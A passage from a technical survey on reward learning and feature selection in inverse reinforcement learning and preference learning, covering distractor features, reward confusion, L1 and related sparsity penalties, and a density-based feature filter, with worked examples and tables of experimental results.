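In Feeding, removing the distractors did not help. The main error involved a relevant feature, the offset between spoon and mouth. Almost every trajectory in the data approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction nearly always went with a higher reward. The network learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A neural network can represent absolute distance, but the data contained very few examples of the spoon on the far side of the mouth.

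A second possible reason is that removing the "distractors" also removed something relevant. The study lists the spoon's position as a distractor for Feeding, but one term of the true reward depends on it.

Itch Scratching shows that a relevant feature can also be present in the pool but in a form the network can't use. To count as a scratch, the tool has to touch the right spot, move a certain distance from the previous point of contact, and not press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to work this out, but more data, a larger network and removing the distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single feature recording whether a scratch had occurred.

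Leaving out relevant features greatly reduced the policy's success. In a separate Feeding experiment, where the learned reward did much better than in the main one, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward could depend on all the relevant features. Hiding the features that described the food reduced success to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

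Those features were necessary for inferring what the expert wanted, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing them. A method that discards features because the robot can act well without them could therefore discard features needed to infer the reward.

The missing features also led the network to put weight on substitutes, including a joint angle and two action components that do not affect the true reward. Unlike the earlier errors, this one was visible on the training states, where the EPIC distance was 0.684 with the food features hidden and 0.165 with them included. Removing too many features can therefore make the network rely on irrelevant ones, which pruning was meant to prevent.

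### Replications from 2024 to 2026

Tien and colleagues (2022) used small networks and simulated experts. Later studies, also with simulated experts, have found the same weakness with other distractors. The problem also arises without preference labels. Baimukashev and colleagues found that IRL failed on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, when it used all their polynomial features.

In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024), Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues added features of random noise to simulated robots. For a running robot, making 90% of the features noise raised the number of state variables from 17 to 171. With 1,000 preference labels, performance fell as the share of noise rose from zero to 95%.

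Random noise can't cause the spinning-arm failure, because the policy can't push it to extreme values. Noise features more likely do harm by acquiring weights by chance, which adds meaningless fluctuations to the reward and makes it harder to learn from. The policy also received the noise as input, so not all of the damage came through the reward.

Muslimani and colleagues reduced the damage by giving the networks only a fifth of the usual connections from their inputs and regularly replacing the weakest connections with more promising ones. This raised final performance in all 15 combinations of algorithm and task that they tried. It worked much less well when applied to only the reward network or only the policy. Noise features that imitated the distributions of the real features did more harm than ordinary random noise, even with 4,000 labels.

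Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a distractor that correlates perfectly with the relevant feature. A robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for each task the larger cube always has the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward still ranked pairs correctly:

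| Task | Same colours, robot state as input | Swapped colours, robot state as input | Same colours, images as input | Swapped colours, images as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

Accuracy far below 50% means the reward has learned colour instead of size and consistently favours the wrong cube. The labels could not separate colour from size, so the result depended on which was easier for the network to use. The network usually learned colour when given images, but did so much less often when given a list of state variables. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped ordinary preference learning, as expected, since every new comparison had the same flaw. Hwang and colleagues' remedy uses the reasons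 people give for their preferences.

### How far better comparisons help

If the comparisons are at fault, choosing better ones should help. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the case in which the trajectories are fixed in advance and only the comparisons between them can be chosen. The paper uses "reward confusion" to describe a learned reward that depends on a feature merely correlated with the right one.

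In three of the six grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and end there, calm water is a good sign that the agent has arrived. If the learned reward is mistakenly based on calm water instead of reaching the goal, the agent can get it by standing still anywhere.

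Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of trajectories ranked from best to worst. It estimates which new trajectory would tell it most about the reward, then asks the expert a few questions to find that trajectory's place in the list. Each placement implies a preference between the new trajectory and every other one in the list, so a full list of 30 trajectories can yield up to 435 preference labels. The expert can also declare two trajectories equally good. IMPEC and ordinary preference learning had the same number of questions, 300 or 600 depending on the task. The table gives average returns over five runs, and the p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were no better:

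| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal in a new place | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The improvement looks substantial in the first four tasks, but only one result is significant at the 5% level. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times (p = 0.08). Choosing pairs by how informative they should be, without the ranked list, also failed six times. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as "not particularly strong", and kept the noise in the labels low.

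They also tested whether ordinary preference learning would match IMPEC if it had more labels. With 1,500 comparisons, five times the number of questions IMPEC used, it was as reliable. More data can therefore overcome reward confusion when some trajectories break the correlation, as when an agent stops short of the goal, but no trajectory in Hwang and colleagues' data broke it.

Another approach is to add comparisons between outcomes that differ only in the suspected distractor, just as trajectories C and D in the earlier example differ in only one feature. If the expert is indifferent between the two outcomes, training on this tie pulls the distractor's weight towards zero. Moya and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, ties do this without weakening what the model learns about the relevant features.

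The choice of ties also matters, because a tie adds no information if the current model already gives both outcomes the same reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore pick the ties to which the model assigns the largest difference in reward. In a simulation with ten relevant features and ten distractors, a model trained with 100 ties chosen this way did as well as one trained with about 300 random ties when tested on pairs where the correlations had reversed.

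They also trained a small language model to recommend hotels. A hotel's true value depended on price, distance and star rating, plus a random amount fixed for each hotel. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated with value in training and had the opposite correlation in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones.

The researchers had a large advantage in these experiments because they knew which details were irrelevant and could alter them to create ties. With a real expert, feature selection is supposed to find out which details are irrelevant. An expert can instead judge that two outcomes are equally good without naming the distractor, but the method then depends on that judgement. A reply to a commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this work, concedes that if people can judge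 only how good something looks after careful inspection, ties can't take the model beyond that standard.

A person correcting a robot can sometimes separate two features by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, simulated a laptop with a cup beside it, where the robot should avoid only the laptop. When the corrections moved the robot's arm away, none of the four models identified which object mattered, because the arm moved away from both. When the robot's path stayed fixed and the correction moved the laptop instead, one model, which received each object's type and the arm's position relative to it, learned approximately the right feature. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth could not connect the correction to the laptop. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so it is still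 unknown whether people would choose to move the laptop when they could push the arm away.

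## How does a sparsity penalty select features, and when does it fail?

In the coffee example, a weight of 0.05 on wrist speed was enough to make the robot spin its wrist above the laptop. A weight of exactly zero would have given no reward for spinning. A sparsity penalty, which is a term added to the fitting objective, pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a single fit estimates the reward and selects its features without searching through subsets of features.

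The most common sparsity penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. According to *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* (2026), most work on feature selection in reinforcement learning has used it. Much of that work selects features for predicting future rewards when the reward function is known, but the penalty also works for inferring rewards.

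### Why weights become exactly zero

With an L1 penalty, the learner chooses the weights that minimise

L(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)

Here L(w) measures how badly the weights w fit the data. For demonstrations and preference labels, it is usually the average negative log-likelihood. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and choosing it is a separate problem.

The effect is easiest to see with a single feature, scaled so that its square averages 1, and an expert who gives each trajectory a numerical score. Let b be the weight that fits the scores best without a penalty. If L is half the mean squared error, the objective is, apart from a constant,

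½(w − b)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this curve is w − b + λ, which is zero at w = b − λ. That point lies on the positive side only if b is greater than λ. If b lies between −λ and λ, the curve falls until it reaches w = 0 and rises afterwards, so the best weight is exactly zero. The full rule, known as soft-thresholding, is

- w = b − λ if b is above λ
- w = 0 if b is between −λ and λ
- w = b + λ if b is below −λ

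An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)w² instead and gives w = b/(1 + λ), which is zero only if b is. Its pull on a weight is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight gets small. The L1 penalty pulls with the same strength λ all the way down. With λ = 0.5, the two penalties give these weights:

| Best weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
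| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.07 |

If the features are uncorrelated, the rule applies to each one separately. In the coffee robot example, dividing laptop distance and wrist speed by their standard deviations in the data gives them weights of 0.29 and 0.03. Under squared loss, an L1 penalty of 0.05 removes wrist speed and cuts the weight on laptop distance to 0.24. Weight decay, which Tien and colleagues tried without success, is an L2 penalty and would leave some weight on both.

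In maximum entropy IRL, the penalty means that the model no longer has to match the expert's feature totals exactly. Every selected feature ends up with a gap of exactly λ between its expected total and the expert's average. The penalty drops a feature, leaving its weight at zero, if the rest of the reward already keeps that gap within λ. This is sensible for a distractor, but it also removes a relevant feature if pursuing the expert's other goals happens to produce the right behavior, for example if every path that avoids the laptop also avoids the person.

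A Bayesian can reach the same weights by assuming a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, and taking the most probable weights.

### What the guarantees cover

L1 penalties have been part of IRL from the start. In the simplest setting of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the expert's whole policy is known and each state has its own reward, so selecting features means selecting the states that carry a reward. Among all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, Ng and Russell chose the one that maximises

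Σₛ (advantage of the expert's action over the next-best action in state s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

with a cap on the size of each reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the penalty as a way to get a simpler reward that is non-zero in only a few states, and a larger λ gives a simpler one. Doubling the reward doubles both terms, so the penalty doesn't shrink the whole reward gradually as soft-thresholding does. Either at least one state's reward reaches the cap or, once λ is large enough, all rewards are zero.

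A simple reward that explains the behaviour may still be the wrong one. With a sparsity penalty, we could infer that a walker who enjoys every step of a riverside path only wants to reach the bench at the end, because a single reward there can produce the same route.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for a variant of this method. They minimise the sum of absolute rewards while requiring the expert's action to beat every alternative by at least 1 in every state, which rules out the all-zero reward. The guarantee requires β-strict separability, which means that some reward, with absolute values summing to 1, makes the expert's action beat every alternative in every state by at least β > 0. This condition fails if two actions in some state have identical effects, because no reward can separate them.

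When the condition holds, a learner that estimates from samples how actions change the state will, with high probability, infer a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in the real environment. For n states and k actions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β². In the experiments, which used only five to ten states, β was about 0.0032, so 1/β² was nearly 100,000. Komanduru and Honorio acknowledge that it may be hard to tell in practice whether a problem is separable, and offer a check based on the size of the inferred reward.

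On small random problems, their method succeeded almost every time once it had about the predicted number of samples, while Ng and Russell's version succeeded far less often. Both versions penalise the L1 norm, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. Success meant that the expert's policy was optimal under the inferred reward. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the reward is non-zero in the right states, and the experiments didn't test that.

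A more useful result for large pools comes from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They limit the L1 norm of the weights to 1 instead of penalising it, which comes to much the same thing, since a tighter limit acts like a larger λ. Suppose the expert's true weights satisfy the limit and no feature value exceeds R in size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy then falls short of the expert's by at most ε, if the number of demonstrations is at least

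N = (32R²/ε²) · log(2d/δ)

where d is the number of candidate features, and each demonstration is long enough. The pool size appears only inside a logarithm. At 95% confidence, going from the 30 jet features to the 4,059 cubic features of the Ant robot multiplies the required number by only about 1.7. But this too is a guarantee about performance under the expert's reward, in the environment where the expert acted. A learner can meet it with the wrong features.

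### Does the penalty bring the reward closer to the truth?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also measured the error in the reward itself. They used a grid of 36 cells where the true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero everywhere else, with restrictions on how often the agent could enter certain areas. The pool had one feature per cell. They compared a limit on the L1 norm with a limit on the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), using between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations and ten separate datasets for each amount. The L1 limit gave rewards much closer to the true one, even when the learner ignored the restrictions.

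They expect that sparsity explains the L1 limit's advantage, though they didn't test this separately. The shapes of the two limits make it plausible. With two weights, the L1 limit restricts them to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and the best point is often a corner, where one weight is zero. The L2 limit restricts them to a disc, which has no corners.

However, the test conditions were favorable to L1. In the true reward, 34 of the 36 weights were zero. The L1 and L2 limits also equaled the true reward's norms, which are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for L1 and 1/√2 for L2. Nobody would know these norms for a real expert. The pool also had no near-duplicate features, since there was one feature per cell.

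Robot arms are a harder case, because their features overlap. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) uses an L1 penalty to select features of a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Its tasks include choosing a posture for an arm that can hold its hand in the same place in many ways, and planning movements to grasp and manipulate objects. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page, *inverse optimal control*, the researchers wanted to be able to specify "a broad number of basis functions", and they relied on the penalty to select among them. The penalised objective is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The method outperformed earlier algorithms when there were many dimensions, but that comparison was between whole algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the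 penalty.

Some ways of fixing the scale of the reward make an L1 penalty useless. In *Inverse KKT*, Englert, Vien and Toussaint require the weights of a robot's cost function to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Every permitted set of weights then has an L1 norm of 1, so the penalty is constant. They suggest subtracting the sum of squared weights from the loss, which favours concentrating the weight on few features, or requiring the weights' p-th powers to sum to 1, with p above 2. Either change can create false minima. Requiring non-negative weights can also make some weights zero without any penalty. In a simulated task with three demonstrations of a robot sliding a box, Englert and colleagues started with 537 parameters, and their method selected features such as the position of the box relative to its target.

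*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) applies an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, to each change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. Each step should therefore change only the weights of the features that matter most for that step. All weights start at 0.01, so a feature whose weight never changes stays in the reward. The penalty makes learning steadier, but it doesn't select features in the usual sense.

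The elastic net helped in a test where a simulated point had to reach a target past four obstacles. The basic algorithm failed completely. Adding shortened copies of the trajectories got some runs to the target, and also adding the elastic net improved the behaviour further, though the point still hit obstacles. The algorithm worked best with a third addition, a rule for accepting or rejecting each step. For a simulated seven-jointed arm with 37 features, Mehrdad and colleagues dropped the elastic net and kept every weight between 0 and 1.

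### Penalising the number of unknown features

Shehab and colleagues apply a sparsity penalty without any list of candidates. They assume that the expert's reward changes over time and that a few feature functions explain it throughout, with weights that vary from step to step:

rₜ(s, a) = α₁ₜ u₁(s, a) + α₂ₜ u₂(s, a) + …

The learner knows neither the features u nor the weights α. The rewards at each time step form a column with one entry for each state-action pair, and the columns side by side form a matrix. If two features explain all the rewards, every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns, so the matrix has a rank of at most 2. Among all reward matrices that are consistent with the expert's policy, the one with the lowest rank therefore needs the fewest features.

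Minimising rank is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so replacing it with their sum is the same idea as the L1 penalty, applied to singular values instead of weights.

They tested it on a grid of 25 cells with a home and a source of water, where the agent's desire for each drifted over 50 steps. They then used the learned rewards to plan in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that tend to hold the agent. The table gives log-likelihoods for trajectories produced by the true reward, and values nearer zero are better:

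| Reward used for planning | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Lowest nuclear norm | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The nuclear norm did best even though the maximum entropy learner received the true features. But that learner had to assume a constant reward, which was false here. The methods in this comparison also learned from the expert's exact policy, so the table doesn't show how well they would transfer from a limited number of demonstrations.

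The method finds how many features there are, but not which ones the expert has in mind. For example, a reward of 2 for home and 1 for water can also be written as 1.5 × (home + water) + 0.5 × (home − water). Shehab and colleagues had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. If the expert's goals never change, the matrix has rank 1, and the method would return the whole reward as a single feature.

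In a related experiment in the same work, a preference for simplicity led the learner to miss real changes in the reward. The true reward changed five times, but the learner looked for the one with the fewest changes. It found about one change with 200,000 trajectories and needed 8 million to find all five.

### A distractor that the penalty prefers

An L1 penalty can select the wrong feature even with unlimited data and a sparse true reward. Suppose a laptop stands at the left edge of the table, a person sits at the front, and an apple lies in the corner between them. The expert wants the cup far from the laptop and far from the person, with a weight of 1 on each distance, and doesn't care about the apple. After scaling, all three distances have mean 0 and variance 1. The distances to the laptop and the person are uncorrelated, but the distance to the apple has a correlation of 0.6 with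 each.

The expert scores endless trajectories, and the learner minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty. The best weights are:

| Penalty λ | Laptop | Person | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| 0.3 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the inferred weights are exactly right. Any penalty between 0 and 1.2 puts weight on the apple. Above about 0.47, the apple has the largest weight of the three features, and from 0.7 it is the only one left, until all the weights are zero at 1.2. No positive penalty therefore selects only the laptop and the person.

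This happens because one unit of weight on the apple approximates the effect of 0.6 units on the laptop and 0.6 on the person. Swapping them replaces 1.2 units of weight with 1, so the L1 norm falls by 0.2. The fit gets worse, because the apple's distance isn't a perfect mixture of the other two. But the fitting loss grows with the square of the amount swapped, while the penalty falls in proportion to it, so a small enough swap always lowers their sum. The best amount is 0.2λ/0.28 ≈ 0.714λ, where 0.28 is the part of the apple's variance that the other two features can't explain.

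The general rule is the irrepresentable condition, which Zhao and Yu named in 2006. It uses the coefficients from an ordinary least squares regression of each distractor on the relevant features. Each coefficient is multiplied by +1 if the expert's true weight on that feature is positive and by −1 if it is negative, and the results are added. For the penalty to select the right features reliably, the absolute value of this sum must be below 1 for every distractor. Here the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. With correlations of 0.4, the sum would be 0.8, and the apple would get no weight at any penalty.

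The signs matter too. If the expert wanted the cup far from the laptop but close to the person, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and L1 would correctly ignore the apple. Nobody can fully check the condition in advance, because it depends on which features are relevant and in which direction, which the learner is still trying to find out.

Small correlations add up when many features are relevant. For example, a linear reward might have 13 relevant features (the number in the Land task), all uncorrelated with each other and with positive weights. If a distractor has a correlation of 0.08 with each of them, the correlations sum to 1.04, which breaks the condition. L1 is therefore safest when the true reward depends on few features, which is also when sparsity is a reasonable assumption.

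As data accumulate, researchers usually lower λ, and the weight on the apple shrinks with it. Predictions approach the truth even though the set of selected features stays wrong. Even that small weight may be enough to harm a policy trained on the reward.

The example uses squared loss to keep the arithmetic simple, but likelihoods have the same problem. For maximum entropy IRL, the relevant correlations are across the trajectories to which the model gives high probability, so they depend on the environment. If the apple is in a different place in each scene, its distance can no longer substitute for the other two, and the condition can hold.

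### Units, near-duplicates and shrinkage

The penalty depends on the units of each feature. A weight of −1 on height in metres expresses the same preference as a weight of −0.01 on height in centimetres, but its penalty is a hundred times as large. Changing a feature's units can therefore determine whether it is kept. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation before fitting. For preference labels, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference in the feature's value between the two trajectories in each pair.

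Standardising features can mislead when the data come from experts, because experts tightly control what they care about most. Suppose an expert has a weight of −10 on the cup's tilt in radians and 1 on laptop distance in metres. If the demonstrations have standard deviations of 0.02 radians and 0.3 metres, the standardised weights are −0.2 and 0.3, so a penalty can remove tilt first, even though the expert cares about it a great deal. It is better to calculate the standard deviations from a varied set of trajectories that includes bad ones.

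Near-duplicate features cause a different problem. When the apple is right beside the laptop, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have an L1 norm of 1, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. Which feature stays depends on random variation in the data or the details of the algorithm. A researcher who sees only the final list may conclude that the expert cares about apples and is indifferent to laptops.

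L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps. In noisy models of the expert, smaller weights mean less consistent choices, so the penalty makes experts look more careless than they are. Suppose every pair of trajectories differs by one unit in a single feature, and the expert picks the one with more of it 88.1% of the time. The true weight is then 2. With a penalty of 0.1 on the average log-likelihood, the fitted model predicts 78.1%, a drop equal to the penalty, and the weight falls to 1.27. A robot that relied on this estimate would trust the expert's next answer too little.

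Shrinkage can also change behaviour. L1 subtracts roughly the same amount from each weight, whereas scaling them all by the same factor would be harmless. In the soft-thresholding table, weights of 2 and 0.6 become 1.5 and 0.1, so the first feature goes from 3.3 times as important as the second to 15 times. A robot using the new weights would give up far too much of the second feature to gain a little of the first.

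### Repairs

The simplest way to correct shrinkage is to use L1 only to choose the features, then refit their weights without a penalty. This works well if the selection was right or included a few features too many, but it can make the effects of a wrong selection worse. For near-duplicate features, the researcher can use an elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty. The L2 penalty favours equal weights, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0², so the laptop and the apple both stay and the researcher can see that the data don't separate them. The robot will still avoid apples about half as much as it should avoid laptops.

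The adaptive version of L1 does address the irrepresentable condition. It starts with an ordinary fit and then gives each feature its own penalty, λ divided by the size of its weight in that first fit. Features with large first weights face a small penalty, which also reduces shrinkage, and features with tiny ones face a large penalty. The next table applies these repairs to the example with the apple in the corner, again with unlimited data. The weights are in the order laptop, person, apple, and the elastic net has an L2 penalty of 0.5 in addition to the L1 penalty:

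| Method | Weights at λ = 0.5 | Weights at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.36 | 0, 0, 0.40 |
| L1, then refitting | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1.20 |
| Elastic net | 0.22, 0.22, 0.29 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.24 |
| Adaptive L1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0 |

Refitting gives the exact answer at the lower penalty, where all three features remained, but triples the mistake at the higher one. The elastic net keeps the laptop and the person in the reward but still gives the apple the most weight. Only adaptive L1 drops the apple at both penalties, and one could then refit the relevant weights.

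Adaptive L1 works easily in this example because, with unlimited data, the first fit is perfect. Some error in the first fit would be tolerable. If the laptop and the person had their correct weights of 1, the apple could have any weight up to about 0.83 and the second fit would still remove it. But with more candidate features than trajectories, an ordinary first fit has no unique solution, so researchers have to start from something like an L2-penalised fit, which can favour distractors. Biased labels or a missing feature can also leave the distractor with a substantial weight in the first fit.

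A group penalty keeps or removes related features together by penalising the length of each group's list of weights, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). In the fast-jet study, a group could hold a measurement and its change since the previous second. In a neural network, it could hold all the connections leading out of one input. An ordinary L1 penalty can set many of a network's connections to zero while every input still affects the reward through the remaining ones, so a group penalty is better for removing an input, such as the angular velocity in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task. Grouping doesn't ensure that the irrepresentable condition holds, though, and a group of distractors can still replace relevant groups, as the apple did.

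### When L1 is a sensible default

An L1 penalty is a good first choice when the reward is roughly linear in the candidate features, the pool is large for the amount of data, few features are likely to matter, and no irrelevant feature closely tracks a combination of the relevant ones. It also adds almost no computation to an IRL fit, whereas comparing subsets requires a new fit for each one.

With plentiful data and few candidate features, there may be little reason to penalise. The ordinary fit solved the three-feature example exactly. If small weights remain on some distractors, an adaptive penalty can remove them.

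A wrong choice between near-duplicate features does little harm in familiar scenes. For a robot that will work in other kitchens, a sensible procedure is to standardise the features over varied trajectories, use a mild L1 penalty to cut the pool, list the discarded features that correlate strongly with the remaining ones, and then collect demonstrations or comparisons in which these correlated features differ from each other.

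## Can features be ranked before any reward is fitted?

A filter selects features before the reward is fitted, whereas a sparsity penalty selects them during the fit. The filter scores every candidate feature, ranks the scores and keeps only the best candidates for the fit. This is easy in ordinary statistics because each feature can be compared with a known outcome. Demonstrations don't include the reward, which is what IRL is trying to infer, so a filter for IRL needs a substitute outcome to score features against.

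In two papers from 2024, Baimukashev and colleagues use the probability of each demonstration as that stand-in. Under the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is

log P(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) − log Z

If Z is the same for every trajectory, a more probable trajectory must have a higher return. Anyone who can estimate the probabilities from the demonstrations alone can then look for features that rise and fall with them.

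### From demonstrations to a ranking

The algorithm in the first paper has five steps:

1. Build the candidate pool, in this case all polynomial terms of the state variables up to degree two.
2. Estimate how often the expert visits each part of the state space by kernel density estimation. This method puts a small bell curve on every state in the demonstrations and averages the curves, so the density is high where the expert spends a lot of time.
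3. Multiply the densities of the states along each trajectory and take the logarithm. The result is the trajectory's pseudo-label.
4. Score each candidate separately by how closely it tracks the pseudo-labels, and keep the k best.
5. Fit weights for those k features by maximum entropy IRL.

The score in step 4 is an F-statistic. For a single feature and N trajectories it is

F = r²(N − 2) / (1 − r²)

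where r is the correlation between the feature and the pseudo-labels. With 150 trajectories, a correlation of 0.1 gives an F of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3 gives 14.6. F always grows with the size of r, so ranking by F is the same as ranking by correlation, ignoring the sign. The scoring needs no reinforcement learning, and its cost grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Choosing k is a separate problem.

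### Results on three control tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues first tested the filter on three standard simulations. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. In CartPole, a cart moves to keep a pole balanced and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a certain height and loses 1 for every step until it does. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and they supplied 200 demonstrations each for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot. The table gives average true returns over ten test runs, with a published benchmark for policies trained on the true reward in the last column:

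| Task | Candidates | Raw state variables | Random selection | Hand-picked | All candidates | Filter | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 | −467.78 | −846.87 | −214.13 | −220.81 | −216.84 | −156.99 |
| CartPole | 14 | 8.40 | 8.41 | 92.86 | 114.71 | 454.90 | 500.00 |
| Acrobot | 27 | −500.00 | −499.83 | −500.00 | −132.32 | −134.64 | −73.50 |

The filter was the only method that did reasonably well on all three tasks, but it outperformed using every candidate only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, the two methods were practically tied. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations made the full set of candidates fail on CartPole. That may be right, but estimating 14 weights from 200 demonstrations doesn't look hard, and the table doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the whole fit.

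Hand-picking features failed on two tasks, even after several rounds of trial and error. In Acrobot, the policy trained on the hand-picked features never reached the target. The policy trained on the filter's features reached it in about 135 steps, compared with 74 for the benchmark.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the distance between the policy's states and the expert's was "considerably lower" for the filter than for the full pool, although the returns were about equal. Dropping features therefore seems to have brought the behaviour closer to the expert's in a way that the true reward didn't measure.

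### Common behaviour is not always better behaviour

The filter gets its best result on CartPole, where its justification is weakest. An expert that matches the benchmark keeps the pole up for all 500 steps every time, so every demonstration has the same true return, and differences in the pseudo-labels can't reflect differences in return. The pseudo-labels instead measure how typical a trajectory's states are for this expert. Features that describe typical states are useful for imitating the expert, which may be why the filter worked, but they aren't necessarily the features the expert cares about.

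Starting states cause a related problem. Z is a sum over the paths the expert could have taken, so it depends on where the expert started. Suppose one coffee demonstration starts in a cramped corner and has a return of 2, while another starts in the open and has a return of 5. If every alternative from the corner is also 3 units worse than its counterpart in the open, the two demonstrations are equally probable given their starts, and the pseudo-labels don't reflect the difference in return. The labels may also differ between trajectories with equal returns, because a trajectory from an unusual starting position gets a low label however well it goes.

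Chance events distort the labels too. *X-MEN* (2022), which develops a version of maximum entropy IRL with constraints, writes the probability of observing a trajectory as

P(ξ) = exp(return of ξ) · D(ξ) / Z

where D(ξ) is the probability of the starting state times the probabilities of all the transitions. The logarithm is therefore the return plus log D(ξ), minus a constant. Suppose somebody bumps the table in one run out of 100, and the arm recovers without any loss of return. The bump lowers the pseudo-label by about 4.6, as much as losing 4.6 units of return would, and any feature that changes when the table shakes will appear to matter.

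*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a different model for environments with random transitions. That model counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knew at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The filter doesn't separate the two. Its tests didn't reveal this weakness because, in these simulations, an action always has the same effect in the same state.

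Step 3 also treats the states along a trajectory as independent. Suppose a robot's knee is bent half the time and straight half the time, and the expert switches between the two in one step out of ten. A trajectory that stays bent for four steps has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, while one that switches at every step has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1³, or 0.0005. The product of densities gives both 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the jerky movement looks as typical as the steady one.

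### Four walking and running robots

In their second paper, Baimukashev and colleagues corrected this mistake. The new pseudo-label takes the order of the states into account:

log P(ξ) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

The bracketed term is the log probability of the next state given the current one. In the knee example, this formula gives the right answer for both movements.

The correction requires the density of pairs of states, which is harder to estimate. For the Ant, with 27 state variables, a pair has 54 dimensions. If each dimension independently followed a bell curve, only about one point in a billion would lie within one standard deviation of the average in all of them, but 150 demonstrations of 1,000 steps contain only 150,000 points. A robot's joints move together, so the real problem is easier, but the estimates are probably still rough.

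The second paper also added bad trajectories to the scoring. These came from policies trained for only 40,000 steps, and each received a random pseudo-label from the range covered by the lowest tenth of the expert's labels. This is sensible because a feature that the expert always keeps at the same value can't correlate with anything across expert demonstrations alone. But the labels for the bad trajectories only record somebody's judgement that the behaviour is worse, whereas the expert's labels are estimated probabilities. With a human expert, someone would have to supply that judgement and find suitable trajectories.

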